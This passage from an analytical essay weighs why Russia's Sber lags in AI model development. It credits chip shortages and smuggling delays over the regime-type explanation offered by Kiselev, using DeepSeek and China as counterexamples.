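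DeepSeek also shows that a company's progress depends on more than its chips. It pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for China with the same arithmetic speed, and caught up with much richer American companies. If Sber has had thousands of H100s since 2024, it could have attempted something similar, but it was more than a year behind.

China is also the main problem with Kiselev's argument. He writes that regimes where a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation, but he also names DeepSeek as one of the models transforming the world economy. China has one-party rule and no independent courts, yet it produces most of the best open-weight models. It also has a huge market, many competing private companies and far more chips than Russia. Weak courts evidently don't prevent a country with those advantages from building good models.

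Compute has become a more serious limit since 2022. T-invariant expected Russia to stay two to three years behind in hardware, because smugglers can move large quantities of a chip only once it is common. The H100s from India arrived about two years after the chip's release, which fits this forecast. With 9,000 H100s, Sber can train a GigaChat 4, but it can't run dozens of large experiments at once, which is how leading laboratories find better methods. German Gref complained about this in September.

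If Sber had ten times as many chips, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. It would probably get a clearly better model, and it could serve agents to millions of people. But it would still have fewer experienced researchers than its American and Chinese rivals and earn most of its money in one medium-sized market. Kiselev's explanation works best for why Russia was behind when the sanctions began, but the chip shortage does more to explain why it has had so much trouble catching up.
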